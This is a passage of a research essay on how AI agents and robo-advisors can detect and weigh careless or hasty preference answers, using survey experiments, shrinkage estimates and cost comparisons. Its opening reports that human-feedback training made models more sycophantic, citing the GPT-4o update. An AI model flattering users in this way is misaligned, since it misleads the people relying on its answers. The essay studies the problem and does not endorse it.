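On average, people preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly, and often in cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter. But this preference varied widely. When users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

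Even a slight bias in people's ratings can matter once a developer trains a model to maximize those ratings. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the fine-tuned versions were half a point more sycophantic than the others on a 10-point scale. People gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

Before releasing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI tested it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The test couldn't give much warning of problems because OpenAI measured success partly by thumbs-up clicks, which it had also used in training. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI followed the users' feedback and released it.

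## Does asking again produce a better answer?

A travel agent AI that has only one answer from a user can't tolerate a bad one the way a developer with millions of ratings can, but it can ask the user again if the answer is doubtful.

The lightest remedy is to ask fewer questions. In *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback*, Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues (2017) placed the same seven questions near the start of a survey (questions 4 to 10) for some people and near the end (60 to 66) for others. When the questions came late, people more often answered too fast to have read them. This is only indirect evidence for short forms, since nobody got a shorter survey. Still, robo-advisors could start by cutting questions whose answers they never use.

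### Messages, pledges and pauses

Conrad and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a website can slow people down. In each of six experiments, they timed people on seven questions, most of which asked for a number, such as how many overnight trips the person had taken in the past two years. They counted an answer as speeding if it took less than 350 milliseconds per word. In the control groups, between 37% and 85% of people sped at least once.

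In the other groups, people who answered too fast saw a message that began "You seem to have responded very quickly", asked them to give the question enough thought and offered a chance to go back. Speeders in these groups sped through 10% to 24% fewer questions than speeders in the control groups. In one experiment, they averaged 2.1 such questions, compared with 2.7 in the control group. Showing the message once worked about as well as showing it after every fast answer, and it worked equally well early and late in the survey.

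The slower answers weren't clearly better, though. One experiment used simple arithmetic questions, so the researchers could check the answers. With the message, 22.6% of people got at least six of the seven right, compared with 22.0% without it. People with some college education but no bachelor's degree improved from 16.0% to 22.2%. Conrad and colleagues think the questions were hard enough for this group to need care but not too hard to solve. The less educated and more educated groups both did slightly worse with the message, so the improvement may be due to chance.

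In the same experiment, half the participants first saw a reminder that careful reading mattered and were asked to promise to read carefully, and 99% promised. They then sped through 2.0 questions on average, compared with 2.4 for the rest. Among college graduates, the pledge raised the share with at least six right answers from 26.8% to 38.8%. Of the people who had made the pledge and could also get the message, 6.2% gave the same answer to every question in a later block, compared with about 12% in the other three groups.

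Few people quit because of the messages, but someone who reads a preference question properly can still get one if she already knows her answer, a problem that arithmetic questions don't raise. Under the rule of 350 milliseconds per word, answering a 15-word question about risk in less than just over five seconds triggers the message. Conrad and colleagues cite a median reading speed of about 215 milliseconds per word for American college students, so a typical student would finish reading the question in 3.2 seconds and could answer before the limit. The message also shows careless users that the app is timing them. They can then wait a few seconds before clicking, which makes response time less useful for detecting them.

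A forced pause applies to everyone, so it doesn't single out any user as careless, and it made choices less noisy in Kirchler and colleagues' experiments. Most users will find a pause annoying, so it makes most sense on the one or two questions that decide the outcome. At the Chinese robo-advisor, that would be the question with the no-loss option.

### Repeating the question and rewording it

Asking the same question again helps somewhat. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reviews several such experiments. In one, by Breig and Feldman, people made the same 25 risky choices twice and could then revise some of them. Their consistency score, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.676 to 0.761, about a quarter of the possible improvement. The gain might have been larger if people could have revised every choice.

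Stating the consequence of an answer could also help the man who read the scale backwards, but the wording can steer people. A robo-advisor can say that a 40% fall would take $40,000 from a $100,000 investment or that it would leave $60,000. Benjamin and colleagues describe two similar experiments, in which people chose between medical or public health programmes after seeing the lives saved, the lives lost or both. When people saw both, the share who chose the risky programme was between the shares for each figure alone. Giving both figures therefore seems safer than picking one, though the result in the middle isn't necessarily what people would want on reflection.

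Asking people to write down their reasons also weakens the effect of wording. It removed the effect in one experiment and reduced it in three others. But Benjamin and colleagues warn that explaining a choice can make people worse at decisions that depend on feelings.

### Showing people that they contradicted themselves

The most intensive remedy is to show people two of their conflicting answers on one screen and ask about the conflict. Benjamin and colleagues tried this with 596 Cornell students, who made hypothetical investment choices for their retirement. The amounts in these choices were what the student could spend each year from age 65, with no other money.

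In one version, a safe investment at 35 leads to $100,000 a year. A risky investment does well or badly with equal probability, and the student chooses again at 50. After a good result, the student chooses between a certain $150,000 and an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000. After a bad result, the choice is between a certain $72,000 and an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000.

The researchers asked about these choices in seven formats. In one choice, a student who invests in the risky option and plans to gamble again after a bad result decides whether to also gamble after a good one. If she does, she has a 25% chance of $225,000, a 50% chance of $108,000 and a 25% chance of $52,000. If she doesn't, she has a 50% chance of $150,000, a 25% chance of $108,000 and a 25% chance of $52,000. One format showed these plans as a gamble in two stages, and another combined the stages into a single set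 of chances. The chances were the same, but 25% of students picked one of the plans in the two-stage format and 43% picked it in the combined format.

The software then showed students their conflicting choices in pairs and asked whether the two situations were different enough to justify different choices. Students could change one choice, both or neither. The software also mixed in pairs of choices that already agreed.

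The main results come from 237 students who returned two to four weeks later and repeated the whole procedure. They revised conflicting choices to agree 46% of the time, but changed choices that already agreed only 1.9% of the time. Each figure in the table is the share of possible inconsistencies that occurred.

| Inconsistency | Original choices | After two sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) | 38.1% | 5.3% |
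| Choosing differently when the same chances come in one stage or two | 26.1% | 8.9% |
| Choosing differently at 50 after turning down a sure income at 35 | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| All inconsistencies between formats | 22.4% | 8.4% |

The third row shows the only kind of difference that didn't decrease. Someone who has turned down a sure $100,000 a year may feel differently about ending up with $72,000 than someone who never had the offer. Benjamin and colleagues think some students may want to keep this difference even on reflection. Having turned down the sure income made students' choices riskier about as often as it made them more cautious.

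The researchers fitted a model that separates each student's risk attitude from random error. The variance of the error fell by about 70% between the first choices and the last, but average risk aversion did not change systematically.

Yet the students did pick risky options slightly more often as they revised. These two findings are compatible, because the typical student's estimated risk aversion (the $r$ in Holt and Laury's formula) was only about 0.67, and with the amounts offered, anyone below about 1.6 should gamble. Slips had made the students look more cautious than they were, as on Andersson and colleagues' early-switching list. The researchers don't know whether reconsidering would change older people's attitudes.

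Benjamin and colleagues looked for a question format that gets the right answer the first time, but didn't find one. People didn't even revise their answers towards what they had chosen in the simpler formats. The sessions took about an hour each, which the researchers admit is too long for financial advice.

### Breaking a rule you agreed with

Students in that experiment might not have cared about consistency until the software raised it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, therefore first asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow. One rule was that if you pick lottery A from A, B and C, you should also pick A from just A and B. Anyone who endorsed a rule agreed to let it determine some of their choices, with real money at stake.

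The 110 participants, mostly students, endorsed each of six such rules at rates between 82% and 90%. Then they broke them about as often as people who hadn't endorsed them. The researchers showed them each of the 468 violations next to the rule. In 47% of cases they changed their lottery choices to obey the rule, in 13% they dropped the rule, and in 37% they left the conflict as it was. (The other 3% were mixtures or changes that didn't fix the problem.)

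People changed their choices much more often for some rules than for others. They did so in 78% of violations of the A-B-C rule, but in only 29% of violations of the rule to take a lottery if it gives a better chance of beating every prize level. The second rule was the most popular of the six, so people may have liked it without seeing how their choices broke it.

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and then ran a new experiment. Nielsen and Rehbeck had also offered people "control" rules, which were the opposites of the sensible ones. In the reanalysis, people were clearly more willing to correct violations of the sensible rule than of its opposite for only two of the six sensible rules, the A-B-C rule and the rule against circular preferences. The new experiment tested the A-B-C rule on 451 people online. Those who both endorsed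 and broke the rule corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 71% by the same measure in the original laboratory data.

That drop matters to app designers because app users, like the online participants, are at home on a phone or laptop. Most of them may leave a contradiction unresolved even after the app points it out.

### Why should the second answer count?

Suppose the travel agent AI shows a user that she rated her willingness to take risks at 9 and also likes to reach the airport three hours early. She changes the 9 to a 4. The argument for acting on the 4, in a version close to the one that Benjamin and colleagues give, has four premises:

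1. There is something she would prefer if she thought the matter through and made no mistakes.
2. An agent that acts for her should serve that preference.
3. Seeing both answers together brings her closer to those ideal conditions.
4. The closer the conditions are to ideal, the closer her answer is to what she would prefer under ideal ones.

If all four are true, the 4 should count for more than the 9.

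Benjamin and colleagues concede that the last premise could be false, because correcting one mistake can make an answer worse if another remains. A client who has just learned how far shares can fall, but hasn't considered that she won't need the money for 30 years, may revise in the wrong direction. The experiment's results are somewhat reassuring. Students' original choices in the two sessions matched 68.1% of the time, and their revised choices matched 72.2%, so they seem to have moved slightly towards the same preferences on both occasions.

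The third premise is harder to defend for people who revise their answers to look consistent. Showing people a contradiction on a screen suggests that something needs fixing. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) says that such experiments involve some sort of "education" or "preaching". Benjamin and colleagues' screens told students that they had chosen one option in one question "but" another in a second. They regret using "but" and now recommend "and".

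Their 1.9% figure shows that people don't change answers merely because someone asks. It doesn't rule out this pressure to be consistent, because the two answers on those screens already matched.

The control rules are a better test because they are silly. One says that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer C to A. Few people in the laboratory endorsed rules like this. Those who did, and then broke them, changed their choices to obey in 20% of cases, compared with 47% for sensible rules. In Bayle and colleagues' experiment, the figures were 7% and 21%. If obeying a silly rule is a measure of pressure, pressure could explain between a third and a half of the corrections. This estimate is rough because people who endorse silly rules may not have understood them.

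An online experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck gives another reason for doubt. Participants took a test of whether they stop to check an intuitive but wrong answer. Those with below-average scores changed their lottery choices to fit a rule about twice as often as they dropped the rule (36% and 17% of the time). Those with above-average scores did each about equally often. If reflection led people to side with the rule, we would expect the higher scorers to do so more.

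### Is there a preference to find?

In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), the economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden dispute the first premise. They object to the picture of a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell, whose true preferences would appear if the shell's errors were removed. Suppose a man in a cafeteria takes fruit or cake, whichever is at the front of the counter. He may do this without any false belief or logical mistake, and if so, correcting errors can't tell us which he really prefers.

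Some of the Cornell students' explanations fit this objection. When they revised conflicting choices, 46% of the time they said they had made a mistake at first. But 38% of the time they picked "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want". Benjamin and colleagues take this to mean that the students had come to understand their preferences better. Taken literally, it means that the experiment partly constructed those preferences.

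The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom Benjamin and colleagues quote, defends a more modest view. He describes a purified preference as "an account, which the agent can affirm or dispute", of what matters most to that person, and he doesn't think this requires a hidden agent. On this view, the 4 has authority because the user has seen both answers and stands by the 4, whether or not it was in her head all along.

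That seems enough for a travel agent AI, but the check needs to be worded as carefully as the original question, since the check may help create the preference. The user should also be able to change her answer again next month.

### When the first reaction is the useful one

The second premise is that the agent should serve considered preferences. Whether it should depends on what the answer is for. If the question is which of two jokes is funnier, a user's laugh is better evidence than the opinion she forms after five minutes of analysis.

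Fear of losses is a harder case. A client may first react to a possible 40% loss with dread, then decide a minute later that she would keep her investments. The second answer is a better guide to what she wants to do, but the dread may better predict what she will do when the market falls. A portfolio that she sells at the bottom won't serve her considered preference either, so a robo-advisor would do well to record both reactions.

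Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), model users whose first reactions lead them astray. A person scrolling through a feed has an impulsive side, which takes whatever is most appealing now, and a reflective side, which also considers what else she could be doing. In a simplified version, the impulsive side takes over before each post with probability $p$ and she keeps scrolling. Otherwise the reflective side decides. If the posts aren't worth her time, the reflective side stops at its first chance, and the average number of posts she sees before that is

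$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $p$ at 0.5 the user sees one unwanted post, and with $p$ at 0.9 she sees nine. A platform that observes only her scrolling might conclude that she loves the feed with $p$ at 0.9. She scrolls more when posts are harder to resist, which leaves her worse off, but also when they are more worthwhile, which leaves her better off. Asking her the next morning whether the time was well spent could help distinguish the two cases.

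Kleinberg and colleagues measure the user's welfare by what the reflective side values, so they assume, rather than prove, that the reflective side should take priority.

### Too many checks

Each check leaves people with less attention for the next. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's main experiment, people left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In a version where people had more conflicts to deal with, the unresolved share rose from 33% to 65%.

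Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user to approve each command before running it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. This rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe and a careful user would approve them too. It also doesn't measure how quickly users responded.

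In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one request partway through a coding session displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the requests with an automatic check. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But the stakes were equally low throughout the session, so they can't explain why people became less careful. Fatigue or habit could explain it, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

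People are much more critical of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do, and reject 39% of them. The gap suggests that one question about the overall aim may get more thought than 50 questions about the steps, although plans may also contain more to object to. Users who tire of being asked can also turn the questions off. Anthropic reports that 62% had either used a mode that skips permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change or delete files.

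An AI travel agent that asks again after every fast click would probably teach users to dismiss its questions. It should ask again only when the answer would change what it does, which it can estimate beforehand.

### A check that doesn't steer

Suppose a user clicked 9 on the risk question less than a second after it appeared. The agent waits to ask again until she books an international flight, when her answer has a consequence she can picture. It then asks, "How long before departure do you like to get to the airport?" and gives her a blank to fill in, because a list of times would hint at what is normal. She types "3 hours".

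"Thanks," the agent replies. "At sign-up you rated your willingness to take risks at 9 out of 10, where 10 means completely willing. Based on that, I would have planned on one hour. Three hours would mean more waiting but a lower chance of missing the flight. Which should I use for flights? You can also give another time or leave it to me."

She answers, "Three. I was thinking about my career when I clicked 9."

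"Three hours for flights, then," says the agent. "I won't use the 9 to plan your trips unless you tell me to. You can change this in your settings."

The agent never asks whether she is sure, because that would imply she is wrong. It joins her two answers with "and", and it describes both arrival times in the same way, with one advantage and one drawback each. It should also vary which time it lists first from user to user. Repeating what 10 means gives someone who read the scale backwards a chance to notice. Someone with no opinion can leave the decision to the agent.

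If she had typed "1 hour", the agent would have accepted it. The woman who loves rushing through the terminal would therefore have to answer only one short question to keep her hour. A user who still isn't reading may type any number to close the box, and a third question is unlikely to help.

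## How should a system weigh an answer it doubts?

If a user dismisses the agent's second question without reading it, the agent still has to decide what to do before her flight. It can act on her original answer of 9, ignore that answer and use the default, or give it less weight than it would if she had clearly read the question.

### Moving an answer towards the average

Statisticians have a standard method for this, called shrinkage. It moves an uncertain estimate of one person towards the population average, and moves it further when the answer is less reliable. If the average attitude is $m$ and the user answers $x$, the estimate is

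$$m + k(x-m), \qquad k = \frac{V_{\text{true}}}{V_{\text{true}}+V_{\text{error}}}$$

Here $V_{\text{true}}$ is the variance of people's real attitudes and $V_{\text{error}}$ is the variance of the errors in their answers. If there are no errors, $k$ is 1 and the system uses every answer as given. If answers are nearly all error, $k$ is close to 0 and the system assigns everyone roughly the average.

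Suppose the travel agent AI's users have an average attitude of 4.5 on the 0-to-10 risk question, with a standard deviation of 2, and that attentive answers contain errors with a standard deviation of 1. Then $k$ is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, and an answer of 9 becomes an estimate of 8.1. The estimate is lower than the answer because many more people have an attitude of 8 than of 10, so a 9 is more likely to be an overstated 8 than an understated 10.

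Hasty answers contain larger errors. If the standard deviation of the errors is 3, $k$ falls to 0.31 and the same 9 becomes 5.9.

### What repeated answers reveal

To calculate $k$, the system needs to know how large the errors are. One answer per person isn't enough to show this, because widely spread answers could mean that people differ a lot or that they answer erratically. *Imputing Risk Tolerance From Survey Responses* (Kimball, Sahm and Shapiro, 2008) solved this problem by using data from people who had answered more than once.

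The data come from the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of Americans who were in their fifties or early sixties when it began in 1992, and their spouses. Respondents imagined being their family's only earner, with a job that guaranteed their current income for life. They could swap it for a job with an even chance of doubling that income or cutting it by a third. Those who accepted the swap then considered a bigger possible cut, and those who refused considered a smaller one.

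Of the 693 people who answered in both 1992 and 1994, almost half gave an answer in a different category the second time. The correlation between the two sets of answers was only 0.27.

Like Gillen and colleagues, Kimball and colleagues treat what a person's answers have in common as the attitude and the rest as error, which assumes that attitudes never change. Some errors could recur every time a person hears the same wording. Later rounds of the survey used a different version of the question, which helped the researchers separate these errors from real attitudes. The new version offered a choice between two new jobs, because people who refused to leave their current job might have been attached to it rather than cautious. The original wording had made people look about 11% less tolerant of risk.

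On the researchers' logarithmic scale, their estimates imply that real differences between people account for only about 18% of the variance in answers. The table shows how this affects a single answer to the later version of the question. Risk tolerance here is 1 divided by the $r$ in Holt and Laury's formula, so a higher number means a person is more willing to take risks.

| Largest possible income cut the person accepts | Risk tolerance at face value | Estimate after allowing for error |
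|---|---|---|
| None | Below 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0.13–0.27 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.27–0.50 | 0.23 |
| One third | 0.50–1.00 | 0.26 |
| Half | 1.00–3.27 | 0.30 |
| Three quarters | Above 3.27 | 0.39 |

The correction keeps the estimates in the same order but greatly narrows their range. In standard economic models, the share of wealth a person should hold in stocks is proportional to their risk tolerance. Before any limit on borrowing, a robo-advisor that took the most risk-tolerant answer at face value would therefore recommend at least eight times as much in stocks as one that used the corrected estimate.

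Estimates for people who answered several times can end up further from the average, because consistent answers are stronger evidence. Across the sample, the estimates range from 0.09 to 0.73.

The differences that remain seem to be real. Kimball and colleagues found that people with higher estimated risk tolerance held more of their financial wealth in stocks. *Risk Preferences in the PSID* (Kimball, Sahm and Shapiro, 2009) used a second survey and found that attitudes to risk were related between parents and children, and especially between siblings and between spouses, which purely random errors wouldn't produce.

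A robo-advisor could use this method without questioning every client twice. Most people in the 2008 sample answered only once, but the minority who answered again showed how much error to expect from everyone. But a client who has really become more cautious, perhaps after losing a job, looks the same as a client who made a mistake.

The method also corrects everyone's answers as if they were equally unreliable. Two clients who give the same answer get the same estimate, even if one spent a minute on the question and the other spent a second.

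### One answer, two explanations

The system can treat those two clients differently by combining shrinkage with the chance that an answer is careless. Suppose 10% of the travel agent AI's users are careless and click each number from 0 to 10 equally often. The other 90% are attentive, with the attitudes and errors described above.

Out of 1,000 users, about 22 of the 900 attentive ones will answer 9, because few people are that bold, and so will about 9 of the 100 careless ones. The chance that a 9 is careless is therefore about 30%, three times the rate among all users, even though the answer is suspicious only because it is unusual.

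If the user was attentive, the best estimate of her attitude is 8.1. If she was careless, her answer says nothing about her, so the best estimate is the average of 4.5. Weighting the two by their probabilities gives

$$0.70 \times 8.1 + 0.30 \times 4.5 \approx 7.0$$

Now suppose she answered very quickly, and an answer that fast is five times as likely from a careless user as from an attentive one. The chance that she was careless rises to about 68%, and the estimate falls to 5.7.

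| Answer | Chance that it is careless | Estimate | Chance if very fast | Estimate if very fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 2.7 | 35% | 3.2 |
| 5 | 6% | 4.9 | 23% | 4.8 |
| 7 | 10% | 6.3 | 35% | 5.8 |
| 9 | 30% | 7.0 | 68% | 5.7 |

Speed hardly matters for a 5, because the system would have guessed about 5 anyway. For a 9 it matters a lot.

At normal speed, an answer of 10 gives about the same estimate as a 9, because the bolder answer is also more suspicious. Among very fast answers, a 10 gives a lower estimate than a 9, about 5.4. A user who honestly answered 10 to stress how bold she is would be surprised that the agent treated her as more cautious than if she had answered 9.

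The results depend on the assumed share of careless users. If that share rises from 5% to 15%, the chance that a 9 is careless rises from 17% to 40%, and the estimate falls from 7.5 to 6.7. The firm would have to estimate the share from its own users, for instance with the detection indices, because published rates vary too much to be a safe substitute.

### People who mean it

The user who loves rushing through the terminal really is a 9. She answers quickly because she knows her answer at once, but the system lowers her rating to 5.7. The correction makes estimates more accurate on average but less accurate for people like her, while estimates for people with ordinary attitudes lose almost no accuracy.

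The 5.7 also describes the system's uncertainty poorly. Either her attitude is around 8 or the system has no information about it, and an average of the two cases may not describe either one.

Asking the user again gives the agent better evidence of her preference. If she gives another 9 on a different occasion, the chance that both answers were careless is about 14%, and the estimate rises to 7.9. This assumes that a careless user picks a new number at random each time. If a careless user always clicks near the "continue" button, the second 9 adds little evidence, so the agent should move the options or ask in a different form.

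None of this helps the man who read the scale backwards, because the model has only two kinds of user and would class him as attentive.

### Choosing questions that can survive a mistake

If the system can ask several questions, it can choose each one based on the earlier answers. The simplest way is to halve the possibilities with each answer. A travel planner could offer two itineraries, discard the half of the possible attitudes that doesn't fit the user's choice, and repeat. This is fast, but a single wrong click discards the half that contains the user's real attitude, and no later answer can bring it back.

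*Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that avoids this. It starts with a probability for each possible attitude, $p_k$. After each answer it raises the probability of attitudes that fit and lowers the others, but it doesn't rule any out. It then picks the question whose answer it expects to be most informative. One common measure of that is

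$$\sum_k p_k \sum_a l_k(a)\,\log_2 \frac{l_k(a)}{\sum_j p_j\, l_j(a)}$$

where $l_k(a)$ is the chance that someone with attitude $k$ gives answer $a$, allowing for mistakes.

Suppose a user is equally likely to be bold or cautious. A question that both types would answer the same way provides no information about which type she is. If bold people choose the risky itinerary 90% of the time and cautious people 10% of the time, the question provides 0.53 bits, where 1 bit would identify her type with certainty. If she also clicks at random half the time, those figures become 70% and 30%, and the information falls to 0.12 bits, less than a quarter as much.

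In simulations, DOSE's estimates were about twice as accurate as those from established methods. In a survey of 2,000 Americans who could win money, DOSE was faster than those methods and gave more accurate and stable estimates of individuals' attitudes to risk.

The survey also found a stronger link between risk aversion and cognitive ability than other methods do. But in Andersson and colleagues' Danish data, allowing for mistakes made the link disappear, so how researchers treat mistakes can either strengthen or weaken the link they find.

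How a method like this handles careless answers depends on the kind of mistakes it assumes people make. DOSE has used a model in which people often choose wrongly when two options are about equally good, but rarely when one is clearly better for them. That model suits attentive people, but a careless user is just as likely to get an easy question wrong as a hard one.

Suppose the system thinks a user has a 10% chance of being bold. It asks an easy question that it expects 99% of bold people and 1% of cautious people to answer with the risky option. The user clicks the risky option without reading, and the system becomes 92% sure she is bold. If it had allowed for a 10% chance that any click is random, it would be only 64% sure. This allowance does little harm when people are attentive, and it stops one stray click from deciding the result.

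### Robo-advisors that keep learning

A robo-advisor may manage someone's money for decades, so it doesn't have to learn everything at sign-up. Three recent models describe how it could learn over time. All three rely on mathematics and simulated clients or numerical examples rather than trials with people, and they make different assumptions about the mistakes clients make.

In *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019), a robo-advisor either picks a portfolio itself each month or asks the investor to pick one. Asking takes an hour of the investor's time, which the researchers value at $29.51, or 0.08% of an average investment of $37,500. In their main simulation, the robo-advisor asks the first five times it encounters each of three market conditions, then picks portfolios itself using the average of the investor's choices.

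Simulated investors had a risk aversion between 2.2 and 8.3, and each choice could be off by up to 3 in either direction. Despite these errors, within two years the robo-advisor did almost as well as one that had known each investor's risk aversion from the start. It also did better than investors who chose for themselves every month at no cost, because it averaged out their mistakes.

Five questions were enough because a portfolio can be nearly right even when the estimate is slightly wrong. Guaranteeing a 95% chance of finding the exact value in one market condition could take as many as 25,000 questions, according to the paper's formula.

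The averaging works because the model assumes that investors are right on average, but careless investors usually aren't. Suppose an investor's true risk aversion is 8, and one in five of her choices is a random pick from the whole range. Her average choice will settle at about 7.5, and asking more often will only narrow the robo-advisor's estimate around the wrong number. Alsabah and colleagues say their analysis can be extended to investors who consistently err in one direction, but the robo-advisor would need other evidence to estimate the direction and size of the error.

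Capponi's later model drops the assumption that clients are right on average. When the market has recently done well, clients report less risk aversion than they really have, and when it has done badly they report more:

$$\text{reported} = \text{actual} \times e^{-\beta \bar z}$$

Here $\bar z$ is how far average market returns have exceeded expectations since the robo-advisor last asked, and $\beta$ is how strongly the client reacts. If $\beta$ is 4, a client overstates her risk aversion by 13% when returns have been 3 percentage points a month worse than expected, and understates it by 11% when they have been 3 points better.

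Good and bad months tend to cancel out over longer periods, so waiting longer between questions reduces this error. But clients' circumstances also change, and a robo-advisor that waits too long relies on an outdated answer. In one of the paper's examples, a client has a 5% chance each month of a real change in attitude. With $\beta$ at 4, the paper's approximate formula puts the average error in her estimated risk tolerance at 18% if the robo-advisor asks every month, 12% if every four months, and 18% if once a year.

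Wealthfront, an American robo-advisor, discourages frequent changes to risk scores. It allows one change a month and suggests that people who attempt more than three in a year find another manager.

A robo-advisor's client who has just seen a frightening headline may read the question properly but answer from a passing mood. This error is more like haste than carelessness. A careless click is unrelated to the market, and it does more harm when questions are further apart, because the robo-advisor acts on it for longer.

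In *PreFER* (Wang and Wong, 2026), a robo-advisor recommends an investment and asks the client to score it and say whether it is too bold or too cautious. The robo-advisor works out what level of risk aversion would explain that feedback, so the client never has to state it as a number. It then makes a new recommendation and repeats the process until she is satisfied.

Wang and Wong compare relying only on the client's latest feedback with averaging all of it. In one simulation, the client had a 40% chance at each step of being upset by something, which nearly doubled the maximum error in her feedback. When the system used only her latest feedback, her satisfaction score reached 99% on the fourth recommendation and dropped to 43% on the fifth. When it averaged her feedback under the same random disturbances, the score was 91% on the fourth and 98% on the fifth, and it stayed above 97% after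 that.

Their proof that averaging works assumes that errors are independent, limited in size and zero on average. As in Alsabah and colleagues' model, the errors from random clicks average zero only for clients near the middle of the range. If a client always favours the same end of the scale, the errors are neither zero on average nor independent.

The robo-advisor stops when a client accepts a recommendation, so a careless client can also end the process at once by clicking "accept" without reading. That client gets a portfolio based on the system's first guess, but would appear in the records as a satisfied customer who needed only one recommendation. A firm that uses this method should check how quickly clients accept, and perhaps vary the first recommendation to see whether some clients accept whatever they are shown.

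### Act, ask or use a default?

An estimate of someone's attitude doesn't settle what to do about it, because some mistakes are much more expensive than others. For the airport, the agent can compare arrival times directly. Let $c$ be the chance that the user didn't mean her 9. The expected cost of an arrival time $a$ is

$$C(a) = c\,L_{\text{not meant}}(a) + (1-c)\,L_{\text{meant}}(a)$$

where each $L$ is how much that arrival time would cost a user of that kind, compared with the time that suits her best.

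Suppose the default of three hours is best for a user who didn't mean the 9. Having her arrive one hour before departure costs her $80 on average, after allowing for missed flights and the waiting time she saves. Two hours costs her $10. A user who did mean the 9 wants to arrive one hour before departure, and loses $15 if the agent chooses two hours and $30 if it chooses three. These invented numbers reflect the fact that a missed flight is worse than a long wait.

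| What the agent has seen | Chance that the 9 wasn't meant | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 9 at normal speed | 30% | $24.00 | $13.50 | $21.00 |
| A very fast 9 | 68% | $54.40 | $11.60 | $9.60 |
| A 9 on two occasions | 14% | $11.20 | $14.30 | $25.80 |

If the agent can't ask, it should choose the option with the lowest loss in each row. It should compromise on two hours for a 9 given at ordinary speed, use the default for a 9 given very fast, and use the hour she asked for once she has given that answer twice. In the last case, the estimate of 7.9 would have put her in the 7–8 class and sent her two hours early. The agent does better by considering the two possible users separately than by planning for their average.

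Asking can be cheaper than any of these. Suppose that a question costs the user $q$ in time and annoyance, and that with probability $f$ it settles nothing, because she dismisses it or clicks at random again. If $C^*$ is the lowest cost in the row, asking costs $q + fC^*$ on average, so the agent should ask when

$$q < (1-f)\,C^*$$

If half of the users dismiss the question, the agent should ask about the ordinary 9 as long as the question costs less than $6.75. For the very fast 9, the limit is $4.80. It is lower, even though the fast answer is more doubtful, because the default is a fairly safe choice for someone who probably wasn't reading. Such a user is also more likely to dismiss the question. If 90% of them do, the limit falls to 96 cents.

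At the hourly rate Alsabah and colleagues use, ten seconds of a user's time is worth about 8 cents. The main drawbacks of asking a question are therefore that it annoys the user and leaves her less attention for the next one.

An answer of 5 needs no check, however quickly the user gave it, because it leads to the default of three hours anyway. A check makes more sense when the agent will use the answer many times, because a single check can bring savings on every flight. It also makes more sense before a step the user can't reverse, such as buying a nonrefundable ticket.

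The default should depend on how much harm a wrong choice could do. Clatterbuck and colleagues report strong evidence that most people are at least somewhat risk averse in most situations, which is a reason to lean towards caution when the agent has no other information. But what counts as cautious depends on the decision. Waiting three hours at the airport wastes an afternoon at worst, whereas leaving a retirement account in cash for 30 years could cost a young saver much of her pension. A robo-advisor that treats "no stocks" as the safe default for doubtful answers would repeat the mistake of the employers whose new staff stayed in money market funds.

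People seem to want something like this rule from a chatbot. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared replies to 500 conversations in five languages. When the user had clearly stated a preference, annotators chose the reply that simply acted on it 90% of the time. When the evidence was unclear, they did so only 8.5% of the time. Most of their other choices split almost evenly among replies that asked for more information, checked whether an earlier preference still held, or offered options without committing to one. However, the annotators were judging someone else's conversation, so they didn't have to answer the extra questions themselves.

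Language models were much less flexible. Dey and colleagues tested eight, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, which newer models have since overtaken. When the evidence was unclear, 59% of their replies still acted mainly on the old preference. The models could recognize a better approach, since they picked a suitable reply from a list of four 82% of the time, but only 37% of the replies they wrote themselves took a suitable approach.

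Explaining the possible approaches in the prompt didn't reliably help. But when the researchers told a model which approach to take in a particular reply, it took that approach 95% of the time. A designer could therefore have separate software compare the downsides of acting, asking and using the default, and then tell the language model which to do.
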